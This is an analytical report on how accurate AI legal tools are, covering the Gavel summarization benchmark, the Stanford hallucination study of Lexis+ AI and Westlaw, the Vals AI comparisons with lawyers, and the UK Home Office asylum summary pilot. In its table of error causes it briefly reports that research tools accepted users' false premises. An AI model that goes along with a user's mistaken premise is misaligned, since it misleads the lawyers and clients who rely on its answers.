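Ten of the 12 models had higher precision than recall. Dou and colleagues conclude from this that the models omit key information more often than they hallucinate. The finding about omissions is well supported. However, a model's precision falls when it includes a ruling that the expert left out, even if the ruling is in the court documents. The test therefore gives no rate for false statements, and Gemini's precision of 66.6% does not mean that a third of its facts were false.

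The models omitted more from longer cases, partly because they did not write much more about them. The experts' summaries grew from an average of 470 words for the shortest cases to 1,339 for the longest, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's grew only from 405 to 560. The longest cases also exceeded the context windows of Claude and the open models, so the researchers cut text from the end of every document. The full text fit in the context windows of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, but their recall still fell by 16 and 18 points.

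### Results by type of fact

The models did best on facts with a single value. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored .97 for the filing date, .83 for whether the case was a class action and .80 for the judge's name. The five best models scored about .4 to .5 on court rulings, court-ordered obligations and the facts behind the claims. For these items, a model has to collect several pieces of information from different documents and decide which are important enough to include.

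The five models scored below .2 on related cases, settlements and court-appointed monitors. Gemini's scores on three settlement items were .12, .11 and .00. Such details usually appear only near the end of the documents, whereas the parties' names recur throughout. But only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms and only 15 had information about monitoring, so these scores are uncertain.

Models could often recover the missing information from the documents. When a model read the documents in 16,000-token chunks and updated the checklist after each one, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the summaries of the five best proprietary models. The gain was 37 points for settlements and 46 for related cases. The comparison favors the chunk method because a checklist, unlike a summary, doesn't have to be short. The method also made more false additions, since a wrong value from an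 early chunk tended to stay on the list.

### An agent that fills in the checklist

Expert summaries are expensive and most cases do not have one, so Dou and colleagues also built an agent that fills in the checklist from the court documents. It has six tools, which allow it to:

- list the documents in a case,
- read up to 10,000 tokens of a document at a time,
- search the documents for a word or pattern,
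- look up what the checklist already contains,
- add a value,
- replace a value or mark an item as not applicable.

Each value must come with a quotation and its location. After every action, the system rebuilds the prompt with the current checklist, a record of which parts of the documents the agent has read, and a log of up to 100 actions. Only the five most recent actions appear in full, which keeps the prompt short even when the agent takes more than 50 steps.

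The table compares methods of filling in the checklist on 40 cases. The scores are F1 in percent, measured against facts that people extracted from the expert summaries.

| Method | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting from the expert's summary | GPT-5 | 72.2 |
| Reading all the documents, one item per prompt | GPT-4.1 | 46.9 |
| 26 agents, one for each item | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 43.5 |
| Reading every chunk in turn | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 38.8 |

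The agents performed nearly as well as GPT-4.1 while running on a much smaller model. They used 36% fewer tokens than GPT-4.1 and 59% fewer than the smaller model used when it read every chunk. A single agent responsible for all 26 items did worse, which is consistent with extra questions lowering accuracy.

The agents are not yet reliable enough to replace an expert summary as the standard for judging other summaries. Their low score may be partly unfair, though, because a correct fact from the court documents counts as an error if the expert chose to leave it out.

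### What agreement with people shows about model judges

Gavel's scores depend on language models as judges. Researchers usually test a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, but a high rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose 5% of the sentences in a set of summaries are unsupported. A judge that approves every sentence will agree with experts 95% of the time and find none of the errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

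κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that approves everything, chance agreement is also 95%, so κ is 0.

Dou and colleagues used 160 hours of human annotation to test their judges. Each row of the table uses its own measure, and the last column shows how well the annotators agreed with each other.

| Task | Measure | GPT-5 | Best open model | Annotators |
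|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting checklist facts from a summary | F1, percent | 72.2 | 69.2 | 83.6 |
| Pairing values in two lists | F1 | .85 | .85 | .82 |
| Comparing two single values | Accuracy | .57 | .74 | κ = .57 |
| Rating similarity of style | κ | .12 | .16 | α = .32 |

The α in the last row is another measure that corrects for chance. The models agreed with the annotators on pairing values about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. GPT-5 was much weaker at deciding whether two single values were equal or different, or whether one was part of the other, though this test had only 50 pairs. Agreement on style was little better than chance, but style makes up only a tenth of the overall score.

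The annotators were four undergraduates trained by the researchers, not lawyers. To save time, they corrected lists of facts that GPT-5 had extracted instead of writing their own lists, which may have raised GPT-5's extraction score. Their agreement with the models suggests that a model can apply a fixed checklist roughly as a trained student would. Because neither the models nor the annotators had to read the court documents for this comparison, it does not show that a model can determine whether a summary states the law correctly.

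Small differences between models on Gavel may therefore come from the judge. The 0.6-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 is too small to rely on, but the 13-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B is probably real.

### Legal research tools

The error rates of 17% to 33% that Yuvaraj cites come from Magesh and colleagues, who tested research tools that search a large legal database. A tool that summarizes a supplied document only has to read it correctly, but a research tool also has to find the right law, which may have changed or may differ between courts.

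The team prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly on March 22, 2024, before running them, so that the results could not influence which questions they chose. The set had 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation; 70 about law that differs between courts or changes over time; 30 about simple facts of cases; and 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.

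People with legal expertise scored the answers by hand on two questions:

- Is the answer correct? One false statement makes it incorrect, but an answer that covers only part of the question can still be correct.
- Is it grounded? The key statements must cite sources that support them and that apply to the question. If a cited source does not do so, the answer is "misgrounded".

An answer counts as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. It is incomplete if the tool declines to answer or gives no source, and accurate if it is correct and grounded. Another scorer labeled 48 answers without seeing the original labels and agreed with those labels on 85.4% of the answers. The κ of .77 is high for such complex judgments.

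The table shows the results for the three tools. The fifth column leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, complete answers only | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | over 17% | over 44% | 175 |

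All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal library. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mostly because it often did not give a complete answer. When it did, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw's tool.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which gave them more chances to contain an error. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word, and Lexis+ AI's complete answers had been as long as Westlaw's, the share with an error would have been about

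1 − (1 − .21)^(350/219) ≈ .31

Length therefore explains only part of the difference between 21% and 44%.

The researchers also looked for the causes of the errors. An error could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used law that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
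| Reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's most common problem was search. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Westlaw's tool more often found relevant sources but misread them. In one answer, it reported that a court had recognized the intellectual property rights of players in the online game Second Life, but the cited passage describes an announcement by the company that ran the game. A model could make the same mistake when summarizing a supplied copy of that decision, so Westlaw's errors may be more relevant to summarization than those of Lexis+ AI.

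The researchers chose difficult questions to test whether searching a legal library had solved the problem of hallucination, as vendors had suggested. The 17% and 33% rates therefore do not estimate how often lawyers encounter errors in everyday use.

### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's research tool. LawSites, journalist Bob Ambrogi's legal technology blog, reported criticism that the study had compared LexisNexis's general research tool with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of guides and templates. Thomson Reuters made the same objection and called Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research "the right tool for this work". The researchers replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the tool.

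Thomson Reuters fairly objected that the first version of Stanford's study had tested the wrong tool, and it then gave the researchers access to the right one. LawSites' *In redo of its study, Stanford finds Westlaw's AI hallucinates* (2024) reported that the Westlaw tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

LexisNexis disputed the rate. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told the news site Legal Dive that the company's own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination", but he gave no figure. He also said that an upgrade in late April 2024 had addressed many of the problems. The researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI on April 22.

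Part of the dispute was about definitions. Pfeifer defended the claim that Lexis+ AI provides "hallucination-free linked legal citations", by which he meant that users can follow each link to a real document. That promise rules out invented cases but not real cases that fail to support the answer. When Magesh and colleagues asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI gave a false answer with a working link to a real case that another judge had decided.

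The wording of such claims matters because lawyers may rely on it. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes a US case in which a lawyer cited LexisNexis's assurance of accuracy to justify relying on Lexis+ AI. The lawyer was fined $3,500. LexisNexis later changed its claim. When it introduced the newer tool Protégé in January 2025, it referred to minimizing or reducing hallucinations.

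The 2024 results do not cover current products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study tested neither Protégé nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, which came out in August 2025. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) cites *U.S. v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, but one case cannot show how often a tool makes mistakes or whether the rate has fallen since 2024.

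### Which rates can be compared

Error rates depend on what a study counts as an error and what it divides by. Suppose 2% of the statements in a tool's answers are false, each answer has 20 statements, and the errors are independent. The share of answers with at least one false statement is

1 − .98²⁰ ≈ .33

so a vendor could report an error rate of 2% and a critic could report 33%, and both would be right.

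The table shows how much the definitions vary among the studies in this field.

| Study | What the rate measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Answers with a false statement or a source that does not support them | 17%, Lexis+ AI |
| Deroy and colleagues | Names in a summary that are not in the judgment | 6%, GPT-4 Turbo |
| Dou and colleagues | Facts in an expert's summary that the model's summary lacks | 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
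| Liu and colleagues | Existing clauses that the model reported as absent | 7%, GPT-4.1 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Outputs with information that is not in the input | 21%, tuned GPT-3 models |

Readers cannot rank the models by these figures, because one tool could have all five rates at once. For example, the 45% for Gemini consists entirely of omissions, while the 17% for Lexis+ AI excludes them, since an answer that covered only part of a question could still count as correct.

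Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool answered the same questions under the same definitions, so the difference between 17% and 33% is meaningful for the versions tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 can be compared on every case in Gavel because both could process all the documents. Comparisons with Claude are fair only for the shorter cases, where no text was lost.

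Comparisons between studies are less reliable, even when both studies use the word "hallucination". Legal Dive contrasted the 17% figure for legal tools with an error rate of up to 82% for general-purpose ones, but the higher figure came from an earlier study with different questions and a simpler definition. It is fairer to compare the legal tools with GPT-4 on the same 202 questions. The legal tools also did better there, but by less. Among complete answers, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

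None of these studies measures how often a current model makes a false statement when it summarizes a document a lawyer supplies. Measuring this would require people with legal training to check every statement in a random sample of summaries against the full documents. They would have to count omissions separately, because a model can avoid false statements by writing less.

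## Time and accuracy compared with people

The error rates of 17% and 33% for legal research tools are given without a human error rate for comparison. A tool that is wrong one time in ten may still be good enough if people doing the same work are wrong as often. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores in first major industry GenAI benchmarking study* makes this point about an early comparison in which the lawyers' scores were "anything but perfect".

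A fair comparison gives people and tools the same documents, scores both by the same rules, and counts the time people spend checking the tool's output. Most published comparisons leave out this checking time.

### The Vals Legal AI Report

Vals AI, a US company that tests AI models, published the comparison in February 2025. Law firms including Reed Smith, Fisher Phillips and McDermott Will & Emery supplied more than 500 samples of real tasks, according to LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the lawyers came from Cognia, an alternative legal services company. They did not know they were in a study and received each task as if a client had sent it. Software then scored every response against a reference answer, without information about who or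 what had written the response.

The table gives percentage scores, with Vals AI's margins, for the three tasks closest to summarization and information extraction. The scores and margins come from Vals AI's pages on the four products, *Harvey Assistant* (2025), *CoCounsel* (2025), *Vincent AI* (2025) and *Oliver* (2025).

| | Data extraction | Questions about documents | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
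| Lawyers | 71.1 ± 3.2 | 70.1 ± 5.2 | 50.3 ± 3.6 |
| Harvey Assistant (Harvey) | 75.1 ± 3.2 | 94.8 ± 2.5 | 72.1 ± 3.2 |
| CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | 73.2 ± 3.1 | 89.6 ± 3.5 | 77.2 ± 3.0 |
| Vincent AI (vLex) | 69.2 ± 3.2 | 72.7 ± 5.1 | 58.9 ± 3.5 |
| Oliver (Vecflow) | 64.0 ± 3.4 | 74.0 ± 5.0 | 62.4 ± 3.5 |

On data extraction, the tools and the lawyers were about level. Vals AI wrote that the tools "collectively surpassed" the lawyers on tasks that included extraction, but the four tools average 70.4%, slightly below the lawyers. Harvey led them by 4.0 points. If the two margins are independent, the margin on that difference is

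√(3.2² + 3.2²) ≈ 4.5

so even the best tool's lead could be due to chance. Extraction also got harder as the task grew. When the tools had to find 40 fields across three credit agreements, the best score was CoCounsel's 61.7%.

On questions about documents, Harvey and CoCounsel scored far higher than the lawyers, while the other two tools were within the margin of error of the lawyers' score. On summarization, all four tools scored higher than the lawyers, CoCounsel by 27 points.

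The lawyers' 50.3% could reflect points they left out as well as points they got wrong. If a reference answer lists ten points and the software gives one mark for each, a lawyer who makes five of them, all correctly, scores 50%. A tool that makes eight and adds a false statement scores 80%, unless the software also deducts marks for false statements. Vals AI later suggested that lawyers lost marks in its studies because they write shorter, more direct answers. The longer summary is better for a client who wants every point, but the score does not show which summary contained more false statements.

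Lawyers did better on two other tasks. They scored 79.7% on redlining (marking proposed changes in a contract), compared with 65.0% for Harvey. On research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, they scored 70.1%, while Oliver, the only tool entered, scored 55.2%. Harvey tied with the lawyers on writing chronologies and beat them on analyzing court transcripts.

Vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw after seeing their results, though Vals AI would make the withdrawal public. LexisNexis withdrew from every part of the study except legal research, which Vals AI held over for a separate report. LexisNexis said an upgrade to Lexis+ AI had made the results "out-of-date and inaccurate". Whatever the reason in this case, vendors with poor results have more incentive to withdraw, so allowing withdrawals tends to raise the published average.

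In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2025), Elevate, which sells legal products and services, argues that Vals AI published too little about its method for readers to apply the results to their own work. The post draws on an article written with Adam Roegiest, who also worked on Zuva's tests of fixed answers. It notes that the Vals report was presented as only a "vibe check", although many headlines described it as proof that AI was better than lawyers.

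The tools were between 6 and 80 times faster than the lawyers. Most took less than a minute, but Oliver often took five minutes or more. These times were measured only until the tool produced its answer, so they exclude any checking.

### Legal research and contract drafting

Vals AI published the second edition of its *VLAIR* study, on legal research, in October 2025. The study tested ChatGPT and three specialized tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about US law. For comparison, a US law firm supplied lawyers experienced in research, who could use any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

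The tools scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. Two questions show how their mistakes differed:

- One question was whether California law lets a buyer cancel a deal if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers understood that it concerned securities and scored 100%. The tools scored between 3% and 80%, because they took it to be about real estate or missed the right provision.
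- Another was whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organizations. The tools explained the general rule and its exceptions, and scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers scored 18% because they left out most of the exceptions and cited a weak case.

Both kinds of mistake would matter to a client. The lawyers received fewer scores of zero overall, which suggests they more often gave a partly correct answer where a tool failed completely.

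The size of the tools' advantage is unclear from the published figures. Vals AI reports that the tools scored higher on 150 questions, and that the average margin was 31 points where they won and 9 points where the lawyers won. Over 200 questions, that would give

(150 × 31 − 50 × 9) / 200 = 21 points

but the overall lead was only 5 to 9 points. At least one of these figures must use a different definition.

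The published results omit the three largest AI legal research platforms. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not enter, and vLex entered but withdrew before publication. Vals AI also disclosed that at least one participant is its customer.

LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a contract drafting test in which people and tools also made different mistakes. One task required a 10% penalty clause. Every tool reproduced the figure, but one lawyer wrote 9%. Another task required taking the parties' details from a screenshot, and only the human lawyer got them all. People took nearly 13 minutes per task, while the tools took seconds.

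### Comparisons by companies that sell the tools

An earlier study, *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024), compared models with junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers on contract review, using senior lawyers' judgments as the standard. The best models identified legal issues at least as accurately as the human reviewers. They took seconds rather than hours, at a cost 99.97% lower. The researchers worked for Onit, the company that later developed Olava Extract.

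That cost figure would change greatly if someone checked the output. If a person's review costs $200, the model's costs six cents, but twenty minutes of checking by a lawyer who charges $300 an hour adds $100. The saving then falls to about 50%, and nearly all the remaining cost is the lawyer's time.

More recently, Thomson Reuters (2026) tested its own system on 50 assignments that would each take a person about six hours. The system finished each one in under eight minutes, and its answer was better than the expert's on nearly 40% of them and no better on the rest. Even with a two-hour check, using the system would save more than half the time if the answer needed no major repair.

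University researchers have also found that people gave worse answers than a model. Leodex's *Stanford Study* describes a June 2026 experiment in which law professors judged answers to contract-law questions without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI answers about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as potentially harmful or misleading, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers. The result supports the claim that experts make mistakes too, but the questions were about the law in general, and none required finding an exception in a long contract.

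### An Australian trial from 2024

People clearly outperformed a language model in one well-known trial. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, hired Amazon Web Services to test AI summaries between January 15 and February 16, 2024. The test used five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The model, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, performed query-based summarization. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, it had to pick out mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page numbers and context.

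According to interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at summarising*, assessors who did not know which summaries came from the model scored the human summaries 81% and the model's 47%. The model scored lower on every criterion. In one case, the human summary correctly reported that the submission did not mention ASIC, while the model's included analysis that was not in the document. In others, the model missed a submission's central point or opened with a minor recommendation. The assessors generally agreed that the model's summaries could create more work, because someone would have to check them and the original was sometimes clearer.

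The result is mainly of historical interest because Llama 2 is several generations old. Riotact (2024) also quotes the trial report's warning that the trial tested one model at one point in time, with prompts for one kind of inquiry. A year later, all four tools in the Vals study outscored lawyers on summaries. Part of that reversal may come from the scoring, since the Australian assessors judged whether a summary was useful, while Vals AI's software compared it with a reference answer. The trial also used only five documents, too few for a reliable estimate of Llama 2's average performance. The assessors' complaint about extra work is still relevant, because that work depends on how people have to check a summary as well as on which model writes it.

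### People working with and without AI

Lawyers will mostly use these tools as assistants, so the more relevant comparison is between people with a tool and people without one. A randomized trial can measure the difference. Participants are assigned to groups at random, so the more skilled or motivated ones can't all choose the same group. The recorded time also includes any checking they do.

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first such trial of legal analysis, using GPT-4. Sixty law students each wrote a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a client memo. Graders did not know who had used AI. The students worked 12% to 32% faster with GPT-4, depending on the task, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. Quality improved only slightly and not on every task.

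Those gains are far smaller than the six- to 80-fold difference in the Vals study. The tasks and tools differed, but much of the gap must come from what each study timed. A person using GPT-4 still has to read the task, write a prompt, judge the answer and edit it.

A second trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), tested two newer tools on six legal tasks. Vincent AI looks up legal sources before it answers, and the other tool, a reasoning model, first works through a problem at length. The 127 participants were students in the later years of law school (Werner, *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*, 2025). This time AI improved quality as well as speed, and the researchers called the gain in quality consistent and significant (quoted in LawSites, *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve*, 2025).

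Together the trials are good evidence that AI can help people do legal work faster without making it worse on average. They are weaker evidence about reviewing contracts or summarizing judgments, because the participants were students and the first trial consisted entirely of writing tasks. A clearer and more complete memo may also earn a higher grade for overall quality even if it contains a serious error, such as missing an exception.

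### Asylum interviews in the UK

The UK Home Office tested its Asylum Case Summarisation tool on real cases. Officials deciding asylum claims read transcripts of applicants' interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The tool uses a language model to turn a transcript into a short summary. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024.

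| | May to June | September to October |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60 | 45 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15 | 15 |

Across both pilots, staff logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Reviewing a transcript took 23 minutes (32%) less on average with the tool, which implies about 49 minutes with it and 72 without. Staff recorded the times themselves, and the Home Office chose the two offices because they were available. The Home Office does not describe the split between the groups as random, so some of the difference could come from the staff or the cases.

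The 23 minutes also leave out an important cost. Technical specialists reviewed every summary before a decision-maker saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or lacked information. Staff handled those cases in the usual way. If the 23 minutes apply to the other 91%, the average saving over all cases is

.91 × 23 ≈ 21 minutes

before subtracting the specialists' time. If they needed more than 21 minutes to compare a summary with a 50-page transcript, the process as a whole took longer than before. The department could stop these reviews in normal use, but decision-makers would then receive a faulty summary in about one case in 11.

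Only 26 users answered the survey after the first pilot, and the Home Office set aside the second survey because it had just six responses. Of the 26, 77% felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% felt it gave the right amount of information. Six (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries, even though specialists had already removed the ones they judged faulty.

Some interviewed users said they saved very little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple, so a decision-maker who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for it. Links to the source can reduce this searching.

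The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group, upheld a similar share, and did not trace any faulty decision to the tool. But the evaluation does not report the sample size, and a small sample could easily miss a rare, serious error. The Home Office acknowledged that the pilots were too small to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of applicants, and recommended a larger evaluation.

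In a 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the Home Office repeated the 9% and 23% figures and said it had not yet rolled out the tool operationally. Norris (2026), the minister responsible, stressed in an answer of April 28, also in *Asylum*, that decision-makers cannot use the tool to decide a claim.

Lawyers have questioned how much protection that gives. The immigration-law website EIN reports on a 2026 legal opinion about this tool and another that searches information about applicants' home countries. According to the opinion, both tools create new text for the decision-maker instead of only organizing the evidence, and so filter what that person considers. The lawyers believe applicants could challenge decisions made with the tools, but their opinion is legal argument and does not bind a court. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a June 2026 briefing by the campaign group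 Open Rights Group, calls for an independent investigation and remedies for affected applicants.

An omission can do an applicant great harm. If the applicant mentions a threat once in a 50-page interview and the summary leaves it out, the decision-maker may never ask about it. The evaluation does not compare the summaries with summaries or notes that officials wrote, so it does not show whether people would have missed such details as often.

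### Working out the break-even point

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when a summary saves time. Suppose a document takes 60 minutes to read, while a tool's summary takes 5 minutes to read and 20 to check. The saving is

60 − (5 + 20) = 35 minutes

If one summary in ten turns out to be so poor that the lawyer has to read the whole document after all, those 60 minutes come back in a tenth of cases:

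35 − (.10 × 60) = 29 minutes

The tool would break even if 35/60, or about 58%, of its summaries had to be redone. A fairly unreliable tool can therefore save time if its failures are quick to spot. Slow checking is a bigger problem than frequent failures. If the check took 50 minutes instead of 20, the tool would add a minute per document even if only one summary in ten failed. Yuvaraj's verification-value paradox describes this situation.

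The calculation includes only errors someone finds. A faulty summary adds 60 minutes if the lawyer notices the fault, but nothing if the lawyer misses it and uses the summary. Careless checking therefore makes the tool appear to save more time. The table assumes that ten of every 100 summaries are faulty, and that the full check finds all ten while a five-minute check finds half.

| Checking time per summary | Faulty summaries found | Average saving | Hours saved on 100 documents | Faulty summaries still in use |
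|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 10 | 29 minutes | 48 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 5 | 47 minutes | 78 | 5 |
| None | 0 | 55 minutes | 92 | 10 |

Not checking at all is the best choice if only time is counted. The cost of undetected errors must be counted separately because it comes later and often falls on someone else, such as the client or the asylum applicant. Replacing the full check with the short one saves 30 hours but leaves five faulty summaries in use, a saving of six hours per faulty summary. At $300 an hour, the short check is worthwhile only if an undetected error costs less than $1,800 on average.

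The comparison should also include human error. If lawyers who read the documents in full also made an undetected mistake in five of every 100 summaries, using the tool with the short check would leave about as many mistakes and save 78 hours. Human error would then be a good argument for using the tool, but making that argument requires the rates of undetected errors for people with and without it. The Vals scores do not measure these rates, because the tools worked alone and nobody corrected their answers. The Home Office's 9% is the share of faults that specialists found, and there is no equivalent figure for people.

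Equal error rates can also carry different risks. A lawyer who writes 9% instead of 10% makes a mistake in one contract, but a tool that misreads a standard clause may repeat the mistake in every lease that contains it, so a landlord with 1,000 leases could face the same loss many times. The repetition also makes the mistake easier to find by checking a sample, and once a lawyer knows which clause caused it, a text search can find the other affected leases.
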